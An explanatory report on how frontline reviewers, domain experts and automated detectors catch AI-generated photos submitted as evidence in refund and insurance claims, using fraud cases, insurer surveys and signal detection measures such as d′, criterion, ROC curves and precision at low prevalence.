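# Frontline Reviewers, Domain Experts and Automated Detectors in Catching AI-Generated Image Evidence

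## What is synthetic evidence, and who checks it?

Synthetic evidence is an image that a generative AI model made or altered and that someone submits to support a factual claim, such as that a parcel arrived broken, that a storm damaged a roof, or that a passport belongs to the person applying. Many organisations settle such claims from pictures. A law firm's briefing, Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), lists routine examples: companies confirm identity from photos of passports, banks accept deposits from photos of cheques, employers repay expenses from photos of receipts, and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in photos. Image generators can now fabricate all of these. Three kinds of checker look for fakes: the staff who first handle submitted images, experts in what the images depict, and software.

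*Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025) describes an ordinary case. On 17 November 2025, a customer bought eight live crabs from Gao, an online seafood seller in Jiangsu, China. The next day the customer wrote that six had arrived dead and uploaded photos and videos of them. Gao refunded 195 yuan, about $27, and only afterward looked more closely. The legs were unusually stiff and upright, and the position of the abdominal flaps was inconsistent with a natural death. One video showed two males and four females, and another showed three of each. Gao had shipped four of each sex, so either count was possible, but the two videos could not both show the same six crabs. She went to the police, who found that the customer had made a synthetic video on a phone. The customer was detained for eight days, and Gao got her money back.

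Gao paid before examining the pictures. This makes commercial sense for cheap goods. Practical Ecommerce points out that handling and inspecting a return can cost more than the merchandise is worth, so the seller relies on a photograph instead of inspecting the goods.

On a marketplace, the decision may pass to platform staff who have never seen the product. 肖 (2026) describes one such case in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily. A buyer wanted a refund for a garment without returning it, and agreed with the seller to cut it up and send photographs. In the pictures, the cut edges formed neat zigzags, and a bow and a pattern were missing. The seller ran the pictures through an AI tool, which suggested a composite, and then listed the oddities to the buyer, who dropped the request. The next day the buyer filed it again and asked the platform to step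 in. The seller refused the refund, but the platform granted it anyway. A lawyer whom 肖 interviewed said that platforms often compress uploaded images, which can destroy the original file information, and that sellers who appeal then face scripted customer service and mechanical review, with no effective route to a human reviewer.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, call disputes of this kind "high-volume, low-value". People decide them under time pressure, from a picture and a short narrative, usually without access to the object. Forensic examiners have better material to work from. When police in Hengshan county, Hunan, investigated a man who had claimed refunds on supposedly rotten fruit, they traced IP addresses, cross-checked data and seized 75 phones, according to CCTV News (央视新闻) in *4个月下百余单，男子伪造水果腐烂恶意申请“仅退款”被判刑* (2026). They recovered records of the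 forgeries and of the money, so their case did not rest on how the pictures looked.

Almost no single refund justifies that effort. City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate* (2026) describes a durian seller who spent more than 5,000 yuan contesting a refund of 190.71 yuan. He made a 1,600-kilometre round trip twice and searched the bins near the buyer's home for the packaging. Police concluded that the buyer had faked the pictures of mould, though City News Service does not say whether the buyer used AI.

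The person who submits the image also gains from being believed, which makes reviewing it different from judging a picture on social media. A claimant can generate several versions and send the most convincing one, and can apply again after a refusal, as the clothing buyer did.

The definition covers images that a model invents and real photographs that a model alters. Lu, writing in the South China Morning Post, reports that some buyers photographed fruit they had received and asked AI to make it look mouldy. Older kinds of forgery fall outside the definition. autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* gives examples from the British insurer Admiral, including a damaged car edited to carry a second number plate and rear damage added in Photoshop. These pictures count as synthetic evidence only if a generative model did the editing. A genuine photograph of someone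 else's broken windscreen does not count, even when it is used to support a false claim.

### What each judge knows

A frontline reviewer, such as a claims handler, content moderator or border guard, is the first to check submitted images and handles many of them. Reviewers know what an ordinary claim looks like and what the rules allow, and they may be able to see the claimant's history. They usually have no special training in what the images show, such as crabs, cotton or car bodies. A domain expert has that training or equivalent long experience. Radiologists are the standard example, and a seafood seller is another. A forensic specialist is trained to establish whether an image is authentic, whatever it depicts, but seldom sees refund claims.

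Knowing a subject and knowing image forensics are separate skills. Gao knew how dead crabs lie, and Scott Tannen, chief executive of the bedding company Boll & Branch, knew how cotton tears. Neither needed to analyse sensor noise or compression traces, where a forensic specialist would begin. In Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), Tannen recalls a customer's photos of ripped sheets in which the rip did not look like fraying cotton. One of the images also carried an AI watermark, which anybody could have read without knowing about fabric.

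Subject knowledge helps reviewers detect a synthetic image only when the generator gets the subject wrong. If a model draws a plausible fracture in a plausible bone, a radiologist has no anatomical error to find, and any remaining traces are in the pixels or the file. A forensic specialist might find those traces but lack subject knowledge, such as how a crab's legs settle after death.

Some fakes are caught without either skill. *Telematics data is the one piece of claims evidence AI cannot fabricate*, an article by the consultancy PTOLEMUS, describes a claim to the insurer Allianz that used a photo of a tradesman's van. The photo had been taken from his social media page and a cracked bumper added digitally. An investigator recognised the original picture online. The durian seller compared the buyer's photos with his own footage of the packing.

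These stories make human judgement look better than it is because they are all about fakes that somebody caught. Tannen called the ones he saw "blatantly AI". A fake that persuaded the seller would never have reached a newspaper. Small merchants also combine the roles of reviewer and domain expert, which large organisations separate. The person who opens Gao's complaints also packs the crabs. A platform employee may judge crabs, shoes and toothbrushes in a single shift, and the clothing seller's experience suggests that little of the expert's knowledge reaches that employee.

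### How software reaches a verdict

A detector is software that scores how likely an image is to be synthetic. Purpose-built detectors are classifiers, which developers train on large numbers of images labelled real or synthetic. The classifier learns statistical differences between the two groups, many of them invisible to the eye. It then scores new images, and the system flags any that score above a threshold the operator sets. Some detectors are built without synthetic examples. Tan and colleagues describe one that models the statistics of real photographs with a lossless image encoder, a program that compresses a picture without discarding anything, and flags images that deviate too far from the model. A 2026 review they cite sorts the available methods into seven families.

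A general multimodal model takes images as well as text, so an operator can ask it whether a photograph is real. It answers in words and can give reasons. Its makers trained it for many tasks, and detecting fakes may not have been a major one. This format makes it easy to compare models with people. Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures and response form to 136 members of the public and four such models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. The pictures fell into ten categories common in civil disputes, including spoiled food, torn clothing, car damage, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. Such disputes often depend on one small feature, such as a crack or a stain, whereas much earlier research on deepfakes dealt with faces.

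A provenance check uses software to examine the record of a file's origin and changes, not the image's appearance. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program can attach a signed record, known as Content Credentials, and the software verifies the signature and reads the record. An intact record can be strong evidence of where a file came from, but a missing record shows little, because many authentic photographs never had one and uploading a file can remove it.

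Insurers also run simpler checks on the file and its history. Verisk's *The Democratization of Fraud* describes the data company's own software, which compares the capture date, device and location stored in the image with the details of the claim, and searches a shared database of more than 600 million images for duplicates. The duplicate search can catch a claimant reusing a genuine photograph, which a classifier would correctly score as real.

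### How common is synthetic evidence?

Courts and police have confirmed individual cases. The man in Hengshan placed more than 100 orders in four months and obtained 60 large durians and five boxes of cherries, worth a little over 16,000 yuan. 央视新闻 reports that he used AI software to fake the rot, resold the fruit and was sentenced to a year in prison for fraud, partly because of an earlier fraud conviction. According to press reports collected in OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025), a plaintiff in a Chinese civil case presented photographs that still had the words "AI-generated" in the lower right corner. Tan and colleagues mention a California court that rejected an AI-generated video supposedly showing a real witness and imposed sanctions for its submission.

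Press reports add more cases but give little indication of how many there are. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) describes a Los Angeles pizzeria whose owner fended off a refund claim based on a fabricated photo of a burnt pizza. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), names Amazon and the French retailer Fnac as well as Vinted. In other reports, the use of AI is only suspected. China Daily (2025) describes a citrus shop in Zhejiang that faced three months of refund claims "potentially" made with AI, even though the owner films every package before delivery.

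Insurers' totals are larger but less informative. Insurance Times reports that the British industry detected £1.16 billion of fraud in 98,400 cases in 2024, and notes that the figure doesn't show which kinds of fraud were involved. It includes both staged crashes and false documents. The record £233 million in Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* also combines different kinds of fraud. Aviva (2026) says it sees AI-generated documents among its claims, but doesn't say how many. Admiral's detected fraud rose 71 per cent in 2025, to £86.8 million, and the company linked the rise to exaggerated claims in general. Allianz's widely repeated 300 per cent increase in digitally distorted images, videos and documents compares 2022 with 2023, but without the starting number it could mean a few dozen cases or many thousands.

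The most detailed survey is Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), which questioned 1,000 American consumers and 300 claims professionals between December 2025 and January 2026. Verisk sells fraud-detection software and uses the results to promote it. The headline result is that 99 per cent of insurers have encountered "manipulated or AI-altered documentation". That category includes retouched invoices as well as synthetic photographs, and it counts anyone who has encountered a single case in their career. The "insurers" are individual employees at manager level or above, so the figure is not a share of companies, and the sample excluded many of the adjusters who open the photographs.

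Other answers in the survey are better evidence of how review works and of what managers think of it:

| Question to claims professionals | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI detection tools from an outside vendor | 65% |
| Use consumer AI image-detection tools | 58% |
| Rely on manual review | 44% |
| Very confident of detecting edits to real photos or videos | 58% |
| Very confident of detecting deepfakes | 32% |
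| Say detection tools miss too many frauds | 38% |
| Say detection tools raise too many false alarms | 35% |
| Believe digital media fraud often or very often goes undetected | 66% |

Half of those who rely on manual review require it for every submission. The last row reports what respondents believe about events their company did not detect. That belief may well be right, but a survey cannot confirm it.

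The consumer answers record attitudes. Thirty-six per cent admitted some likelihood of breaking the insurer's rules by touching up a photo or document to help a claim, and 13 per cent found it acceptable to create a photo of damage that never occurred. Forty-one per cent accepted repairing a blurry photo to make damage visible. A photo repaired with a generative tool is synthetic evidence, but the claim it supports may be entirely honest, so even a perfect count of synthetic images would not give the number of frauds. Asked how often people use AI to manipulate insurance documents, 29 per cent of consumers chose "more than 50% of the time", a guess that Verisk provides no measurement to check.

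Prevalence, the share of submitted images that are synthetic, is mostly unknown and cannot be worked out from the number of fakes detected alone. Suppose an insurer catches 100 synthetic images in a year. Claimants sent 125 if its checks catch 80 per cent of fakes, but 1,000 if they catch 10 per cent. A rise in the number caught could mean that claimants are sending more fakes or that detection has improved.

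Overestimating the problem hurts people too. Debevoise warns insurers against overcorrecting and denying legitimate claims. E-commerce platforms marked all of Hengshan county as high-risk, and sellers stopped sending durians and cherries there.

A sound estimate would need a random sample of claims, including those that raised no suspicion, and a way to check whether each one is true without relying on the picture. For damaged goods, that means having the items returned and inspected, which is the expense that refunds based on photographs are meant to avoid.

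## How can the errors of people and detectors be compared?

A person or detector can miss a synthetic image by accepting it as real, or raise a false alarm by calling a real photograph synthetic. The hit rate is the share of synthetic images correctly called synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real images wrongly called synthetic. Test reports often combine the two into one accuracy figure, the share of all answers that were correct, which is a poor basis for comparison.

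In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, members of the public were right 64.8 per cent of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash, a multimodal model from Google, was right 63.8 per cent of the time. People labelled 35.8 per cent of the real photographs synthetic and missed 34.6 per cent of the fakes. The model never labelled a real photograph synthetic, but it missed 42 per cent of the fakes. On these figures, the model would wrongly flag fewer honest claimants than people would, but it would also miss more fraudsters.

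The two scores also come from different mixes of images. Each person saw ten real and ten synthetic pictures, while the model classified all 1,400 images in the collection, of which 1,200 were synthetic. A judge that is reluctant to call images fake scores poorly on a collection like that. With the same hit and false alarm rates, the model would score 78.9 per cent if half the images were fake and 99.6 per cent if one in a hundred were, while people would stay at about 64 per cent. Accepting every image as real would score 99 per cent in the second case.

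*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. Calling every image fake would score 79 per cent. GLM-5.2, a general multimodal model, scored 71 per cent even though it flagged all 21 real photographs. TruthScan, a commercial detector, scored only 49 per cent, yet it flagged no real photographs and caught 28 fakes. Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on real and on fake images, ranks them more sensibly, with GLM-5.2 at 45 per cent and TruthScan at 68 per cent. It does not depend on the proportion of fakes, but it gives both kinds of error equal weight and doesn't show which one a judge tends to make.

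### Separating ability from readiness to say "fake"

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, replaces the single score with two numbers. One measures how well a judge can tell real images from synthetic ones, and the other measures how readily the judge says "fake".

The theory assumes that every image gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is synthetic, measured on a single scale. For a detector, this evidence is the score. For a person, it may be a vague sense that the shadows are wrong. Real photographs produce a spread of values, because some, such as a picture of a creased receipt or an over-processed phone picture, can look odd. Synthetic images produce another spread, higher on average. In the simple version of the theory, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* summarises, both spreads are normal distributions (bell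 curves) of equal width. Where the curves overlap, the same evidence can come from either kind of image, so no rule can avoid every error.

The judge sets a cut-off and says "fake" whenever the evidence exceeds it. The part of the synthetic curve above the cut-off is the hit rate, and the part of the real curve above it is the false alarm rate. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, so the judge can catch more fakes without accusing more honest people only if the curves lie further apart.

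Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Researchers cannot observe the curves, but they can work back to them from the two rates. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, the centre, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Put the centre of the real curve at 0 and the cut-off at k. Then z(false alarm rate) equals −k. The synthetic curve lies d′ further up, so z(hit rate) equals d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

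d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cut-off, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the judge says "fake" equally often for real and synthetic images. A c of 0 means the miss rate and the false alarm rate are equal. A positive c means the judge leans towards "real", and a negative c means the judge leans towards "fake".

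Suppose a hypothetical judge catches 70 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of real photographs. The z values are 0.52 and −0.84, so d′ is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. The d′ indicates a moderate ability to tell fakes from real photographs, and the positive c indicates a slight lean towards answering "real".

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to compare 1,667 adults with 19 multimodal models on the same set of face portraits. Adults in their twenties and Anthropic's claude-fable-5 had almost the same balanced accuracy, 88.5 and 88.6 per cent. The adults had an average d′ of 2.33 and a criterion near zero. The model had a d′ of 3.41 and a criterion of −0.97. It caught all 132 synthetic portraits but also flagged 22.7 per cent of the real ones. The theory predicts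 that the model would have been right about 96 per cent of the time with the same d′ and a neutral criterion. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol had a lower d′ of 3.13 but a higher balanced accuracy, 92.8 per cent, because its criterion of 0.44 was closer to neutral.

Across the 19 models, c ran from −1.10 to +1.45, while the average for every human age group stayed near zero. Individual people may still have been far from neutral, since a group of very trusting and very suspicious people could also average near zero.

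Perfect scores need special treatment because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a count to each cell before calculating the rates. This correction matters a great deal for claude-fable-5, whose d′ would have been 5.50 without it, according to Kim and colleagues. The correction also caps the score on a short test. A person who judged ten real and ten fake portraits without a mistake would get a corrected d′ of only 3.4, so an employer could not use such a test to find its very best reviewers.

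Comparing d′ and c can also help distinguish real learning from extra suspicion. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 32 analysts were trained, their d′ rose by 0.36, while c changed by −0.12, a difference small enough to be chance.

People who cannot tell fakes from real photographs will flag both at the same rate, which is often wrongly assumed to be 50 per cent. Tan and colleagues describe people's 48.5 per cent hit rate on images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the strongest generators they tested, as indistinguishable from chance. But the same people called 35.8 per cent of real photographs synthetic, so guessing would have produced a hit rate of about 36 per cent. Their d′ on these images was about 0.3, which is poor but above zero.

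### The ROC curve and its limits

A detector can run at any threshold, so a single pair of rates describes only one of its settings. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and better discrimination bends the curve towards the corner with high hits and low false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If the two bell curves have equal width, d′ equals √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (2026) applies this conversion to language models judging whether a text is AI-written. The invented judge's AUC is about 0.83.

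A detector with a high AUC can still miss most fakes if its threshold is badly set. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, TruthScan had an AUC of 0.923 but caught only 35 per cent of the fakes at the threshold of 0.5. Reality Defender, another commercial detector, had a lower AUC of 0.890 but caught 84 per cent, with two false alarms among the 21 real images. TruthScan ranked the images well, and an operator with suitable test images can correct its threshold.

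AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including those that flag half of all honest customers. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore emphasises the hit rate at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, where two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely.

The assumption of equal width can fail too. For the people in Tan and colleagues' experiment, d′ is about 0.76 when calculated from the two error rates and about 0.70 from their AUC of 0.69, so the assumption holds reasonably well. For Gemini-3-Flash, the same calculations give about 3.0 and 1.2. Gemini-3-Flash caught nearly every image from two generators but only 14 per cent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Its evidence for fakes therefore seems closer to two separate clusters than one bell curve, and its confidence ratings did little to rank the images it had accepted. In such a case a single d′ is misleading,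 and the hit rate for each generator and the overall false alarm rate are more informative.

### Why most alarms can be false

Hit and false alarm rates start from what an image really is. A claims handler has the opposite problem: the system has flagged a picture, and the handler wants to know how likely it is to be fake. That is precision, and it depends on prevalence, p:

precision = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

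Suppose the invented judge examines 10,000 images, of which 100 are synthetic. The judge catches 70 of the synthetic images but also flags 20 per cent of the 9,900 real photographs, or 1,980. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore only about 3 per cent. If the judge keeps the same d′ but tightens the criterion until the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, the hit rate falls to about 17 per cent and precision rises to about 15 per cent. The number of real photographs wrongly flagged falls from 1,980 to 99, while the number of synthetic images missed rises from 30 to 83.

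| False alarm rate | Fakes caught, of 100 | Real images flagged, of 9,900 | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision if half are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70 | 1,980 | 3% | 78% |
| 5% | 39 | 495 | 7% | 89% |
| 1% | 17 | 99 | 15% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 30% | 98% |

The judge's ability is the same in every row. A stricter criterion makes each flag more likely to be right but catches fewer fakes. At 1 per cent prevalence, most flags are wrong even at the strictest setting in the table. For most flags to be right at that prevalence, the hit rate must be more than 99 times the false alarm rate.

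Better discrimination improves precision, but precision also depends on prevalence. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes a detector with 90 per cent hits and 1 per cent false alarms, a d′ of about 3.6. At 1 per cent prevalence, its precision is about 48 per cent. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same rates to a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, where precision drops to 8.3 per cent. Raising it back to about 47 per cent requires cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent.

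Since operators seldom know the prevalence, the same paper recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of values. It also points out that checking only high-value decisions can raise the prevalence among the cases checked. This works if fraudsters concentrate on those decisions, but not if they prefer small refunds that nobody examines.

### Where should the cut-off go?

The best cut-off depends on how common fakes are and on what each error costs. The relevant measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often that evidence arises from synthetic images than from real ones. Before anyone looks at an image, the odds that it is fake are p to (1 − p). The evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. Saying "fake" is the cheaper choice when the chance that the image is fake, times the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is real, times the cost of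 a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to say "fake" when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If half the images are fake and both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 and the best criterion is neutral. If only 1 per cent of the images are fake, it rises to 99. If a false accusation is also five times as bad as a miss, it rises to 495.

Few images give a moderate judge evidence that strong. In the equal-width model, the best c is found by taking the natural logarithm of the right-hand side and dividing it by d′. For the invented judge, at 1 per cent prevalence and with misses and false alarms weighted equally, it is about 3.4. At that setting the judge catches fewer than one fake in 200, so the best policy is to accept practically everything, and the judge is hardly worth employing. Under the same conditions, a judge with a d′ of 3.6 would,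 at its best c, catch about 70 per cent of fakes with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

If a flag leads only to a second look that costs $5 of staff time, and a miss costs a $200 refund, the required likelihood ratio falls from 99 to about 2.5. At that cut-off, the invented judge should flag about half the fakes and 9 per cent of the real photographs. If a flag instead leads to automatic refusal, a false alarm denies an honest customer the refund, and the company may lose that customer. The claimant's losses affect the cut-off only if the operator chooses to count them.

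*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) similarly distinguishes fraud screening, which may tolerate more false alarms, from art attribution, where wrongly labelling an artist's work as synthetic is a serious harm. For passport offices, Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, discuss morphs, photographs that blend two faces so that two people can share a passport. Their guidance for the US standards institute NIST suggests that where morphs are probably rare, the threshold should be high enough that staff can investigate each day's false alarms. Where the risk is greater, as in remote enrolment, they suggest a lower threshold and photographing flagged applicants in person. They acknowledge that the true prevalence of morphs is unknown, so an agency has to begin with an estimate and adjust it.

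Many detectors come with a threshold of 0.5, which is suitable when real and fake images are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this threshold stops being optimal when the prevalence of fakes changes or new generators produce different fakes. These two changes can require opposite adjustments. For a detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake images, a score of 0.99 means only about a 50 per cent chance of a fake when prevalence falls to 1 per cent, so the threshold needs to be higher. But fakes from unfamiliar generators tend to score lower, so a detector misses more of them unless the operator lowers the threshold.

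Yang and colleagues correct the scores by adding one constant, which they estimate from a small sample of the new images. This moves the cut-off without retraining the detector, but it cannot separate real and fake scores that no longer differ. The version for labelled samples minimises the unweighted sum of the two error rates. An insurer with few fakes and costly false alarms would have to weight the two rates by how common fakes are and how much each type of error costs.

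### Can anyone trust a judge's confidence?

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated judge is 80 per cent confident in a verdict, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better on both.

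Stated confidence could help decide which images in a queue need another look. Kim and colleagues found that the average stated confidence of Meta's llama-4-maverick was 87.5 per cent, but its balanced accuracy was only 58.3 per cent. For gpt-5.6-sol, the gap between the two was 0.1 percentage points. Even with a small average gap, confidence may not show which answers to doubt. For example, a judge could be right 85 per cent of the time and state 85 per cent confidence in every answer. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared confidence on right and wrong answers. For gpt-5.6-sol, it was 8.5 points higher on right answers, while for most of the models they tested in June 2026 the difference was within two points.

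A well-calibrated model can still use a poor criterion for flagging images. In that study, claude-fable-5 had the lowest Brier score but flagged more than a fifth of the real portraits.

Calibration also depends on the mix of images. Tan and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.20 for people and 0.54 for GPT-5.1, but part of this gap comes from the test design, because people saw equal numbers of real and fake pictures while six-sevenths of the model's pictures were fake. GPT-5.1 labelled every real photograph and about 68 per cent of the fakes as real, usually with high confidence. Only about a fifth of its "real" labels were correct in this test. About 60 per cent would have been correct with equal numbers of real and fake images, and 99.3 per cent if only 1 per cent of images were fake. In that last case the model's high confidence would look justified, although a "real" label would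 barely raise the 99 per cent chance that any submitted image was real.

### From a balanced test to a real queue

A test in which half the images are fake estimates hit and false alarm rates efficiently, because it collects many answers on both fake and real images. But its accuracy, precision and calibration figures do not carry over to a queue where fakes are rare, and even the detectors' ranking by accuracy can change. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, GLM-5.2 was 71 per cent accurate and TruthScan 49 per cent. With the same error rates at 1 per cent prevalence, GLM-5.2 would be correct on about 1 per cent of images and TruthScan on more than 99 per cent.

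An operator can recalculate precision for a different prevalence only if the two error rates stay the same, and they may not. Customers' photographs may be more compressed or worse lit than the test images, fraudsters may use different image generators, and people may change how readily they call an image fake when fakes are rare.

Another weakness is the small number of real photographs tested. TruthScan raised no false alarms on 21 real images, but at 95 per cent confidence its actual rate could still be as high as 13 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash raised none on 200, which still allows a rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, if 1 per cent of submissions were fake, only 28 per cent of the images it flagged would be fake. To show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 real photographs from the queue without a false alarm.

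## How often are frontline reviewers wrong, and does training help?

Most of what researchers know about frontline reviewers comes from studies of people who do not review images for a living, such as visitors to quiz websites and paid survey participants. Like most claims handlers and moderators, these people have no special training, but they are not judging real claims and face no consequences for a wrong answer.

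In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz, which showed players random real and AI-generated pictures. More than 12,500 players gave about 287,000 answers, of which 62 per cent were correct. If half the pictures were synthetic and players had no bias towards either answer, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6. Players did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes.

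People did better on a website run by researchers at Northwestern University, which drew 50,444 participants in 2024. In the main phase, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers on 450 generated images and 149 real photographs (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*). They caught 76 per cent of the fakes and called 26 per cent of the real photographs synthetic, which gives a d′ of about 1.35 and an almost neutral criterion. These figures exclude 68 fakes and four real photographs, nearly all because more than 90 per cent of viewers had judged them correctly, so the hit rate on the full set would be a little higher.

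Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested people on real photographs of men and women from a public collection and on fakes made from the photographs' captions. To make the test hard, he ran each caption through the image generator Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic results. In 233 sessions of 20 images, 165 users were right 54 per cent of the time. They caught 52 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 44 per cent of the real photographs, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2. Pavão recruited largely through personal and professional networks and suspects that his users knew more about AI than most people do.

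Scores near chance are not unusual. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites an international study in which 3,002 people scored slightly below 50 per cent on images.

### Why the scores differ

One reason is that the Northwestern team kept only the 450 most convincing of the more than 3,000 images it generated. To measure the effect of this selection, the team reran the prompts for 39 of the chosen images and tested all 482 results. The chosen images were harder to detect than 84 per cent of the new ones. The gap was widest for the most deceptive originals, which only 30 to 50 per cent of viewers had judged correctly. Accuracy was 31 percentage points higher on the new versions of those images.

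Some of that gap arises because an image picked for its very low detection rate owes that rate partly to chance, and another image from the same prompt will usually be easier to detect. But claimants who send only their most convincing version benefit from the same chance variation, so tests with unselected images overstate how well reviewers would do against them.

Accuracy also depends on the generator. On portraits, the Northwestern participants scored between 73 and 76 per cent on Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, three generators of similar age. Pavão used a later version of Midjourney, but his test differed in too many other ways to show how much the new version affected the results. Tan and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having the same people judge images from several generators. Those participants did markedly worse on images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

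Viewing time has a modest effect on accuracy. After a participant's first five images, the Northwestern website randomly limited each view to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit. People correctly identified 72 per cent of both fakes and real photographs with one second, and 77 per cent of both with five. With 20 seconds they caught 82 per cent of fakes, but they were no more accurate on real photographs than with five seconds. Longer inspection can reveal a mistake in a fake, but it rarely reveals anything that proves a real photograph is real.

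Pavão's users averaged 7.3 seconds per image. Rushing cannot be the main reason for their low scores, since the Northwestern participants did far better after one second. Among Pavão's users, slower answers were more often right, but the users chose their own pace, so this may be partly because more careful people took longer.

The two large tests seem to give conflicting results for portraits, which were the easiest pictures in Microsoft's quiz and the hardest at Northwestern. Much of the difference arises because Microsoft compared portraits with landscapes, while every Northwestern image showed people. A portrait has more details to check than a landscape, but fewer than a full figure or a posed group, where hands, furniture and background can all contain errors. Real portraits are also often retouched, which makes them look artificial. Complexity had a modest effect, though. People caught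 73 per cent of fake portraits, 77 per cent of full-length figures, 76 per cent of posed groups and 73 per cent of candid groups.

Photographs of damaged goods usually contain no people, so reviewers lose the clues that the public relies on most. Participants in the Northwestern study mentioned anatomical errors, such as merged fingers, in 61 per cent of their comments and functional errors in only 21 per cent. Functional errors are objects that could not work or are wrongly built, such as a tennis racket with slack strings or a strap that merges into a jacket. Yet when the researchers examined the harder fakes, they found functional errors in 59 per cent and anatomical errors in 51 per cent. Functional errors also took longer to notice, and spotting them often required familiarity with the object. The errors a moderator could find in a picture of a torn garment or a broken appliance are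 mostly functional.

The real photographs in a test also affect the result. Pavão's users wrongly called 44 per cent of the real photographs fake, compared with 26 per cent at Northwestern. Some real pictures look staged or over-processed, and people who expect very good fakes may start to doubt everything. Participants at Northwestern began by calling 63 per cent of images fake and became less suspicious after seeing a few more.

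An individual's score on a short test is a poor guide to whether they would make a good reviewer. Among the 15,205 Northwestern participants who judged at least ten images, 34 per cent got nine or ten of the first ten right. If each participant's chance of judging an image correctly had been 75 per cent, about 24 per cent would have scored that well by luck. Differences in ability probably account for some of the gap, but an employer who hired people for high scores on a ten-image quiz would mostly be choosing people who had been lucky.

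### Photographs of damaged cars

The consultancy Milliman ran a test much closer to a claims handler's work. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Accidents that never happened*, report that people judging photographs of car damage were right 50 per cent of the time, and that experienced professionals did no better than chance. Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, told the Dutch Association of Insurers in an interview that participants averaged a lower 46 per cent over twenty images of flat tyres, hail damage, broken bumpers and broken mirrors. He said scores did not differ significantly by age or by experience with AI and fraud detection.

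Neither Milliman's summary nor the interview explains the gap between 50 and 46 per cent. Milliman also invited visitors to its website to take a photo challenge, so the figures may come from different groups of respondents. Neither account gives the number of participants, how many of them were professionals, or the separate hit and false alarm rates.

Those omissions limit what an insurer can conclude. If half the pictures were fake, 50 per cent accuracy means a d′ of 0, or no ability to tell real from fake. With another mix, people could have had some ability but a strong bias towards one answer. "No significant difference" between professionals and others might mean that both groups were equally bad, or that too few professionals took part to reveal a difference.

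Twenty pictures is also a small sample of car damage, however many people judge them. In Pavão's test, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26 to 87 per cent, so a different twenty could easily shift the average by several points. Tan and colleagues' participants did better than chance on dispute photographs that included damaged cars, so people are not always guessing on pictures of this kind.

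Van der Laan described one fake that people recognise fairly easily, a photograph of a broken wing mirror whose reflection shows the mirror still intact. A reviewer who looks at the reflection can spot the error without knowing anything about cars.

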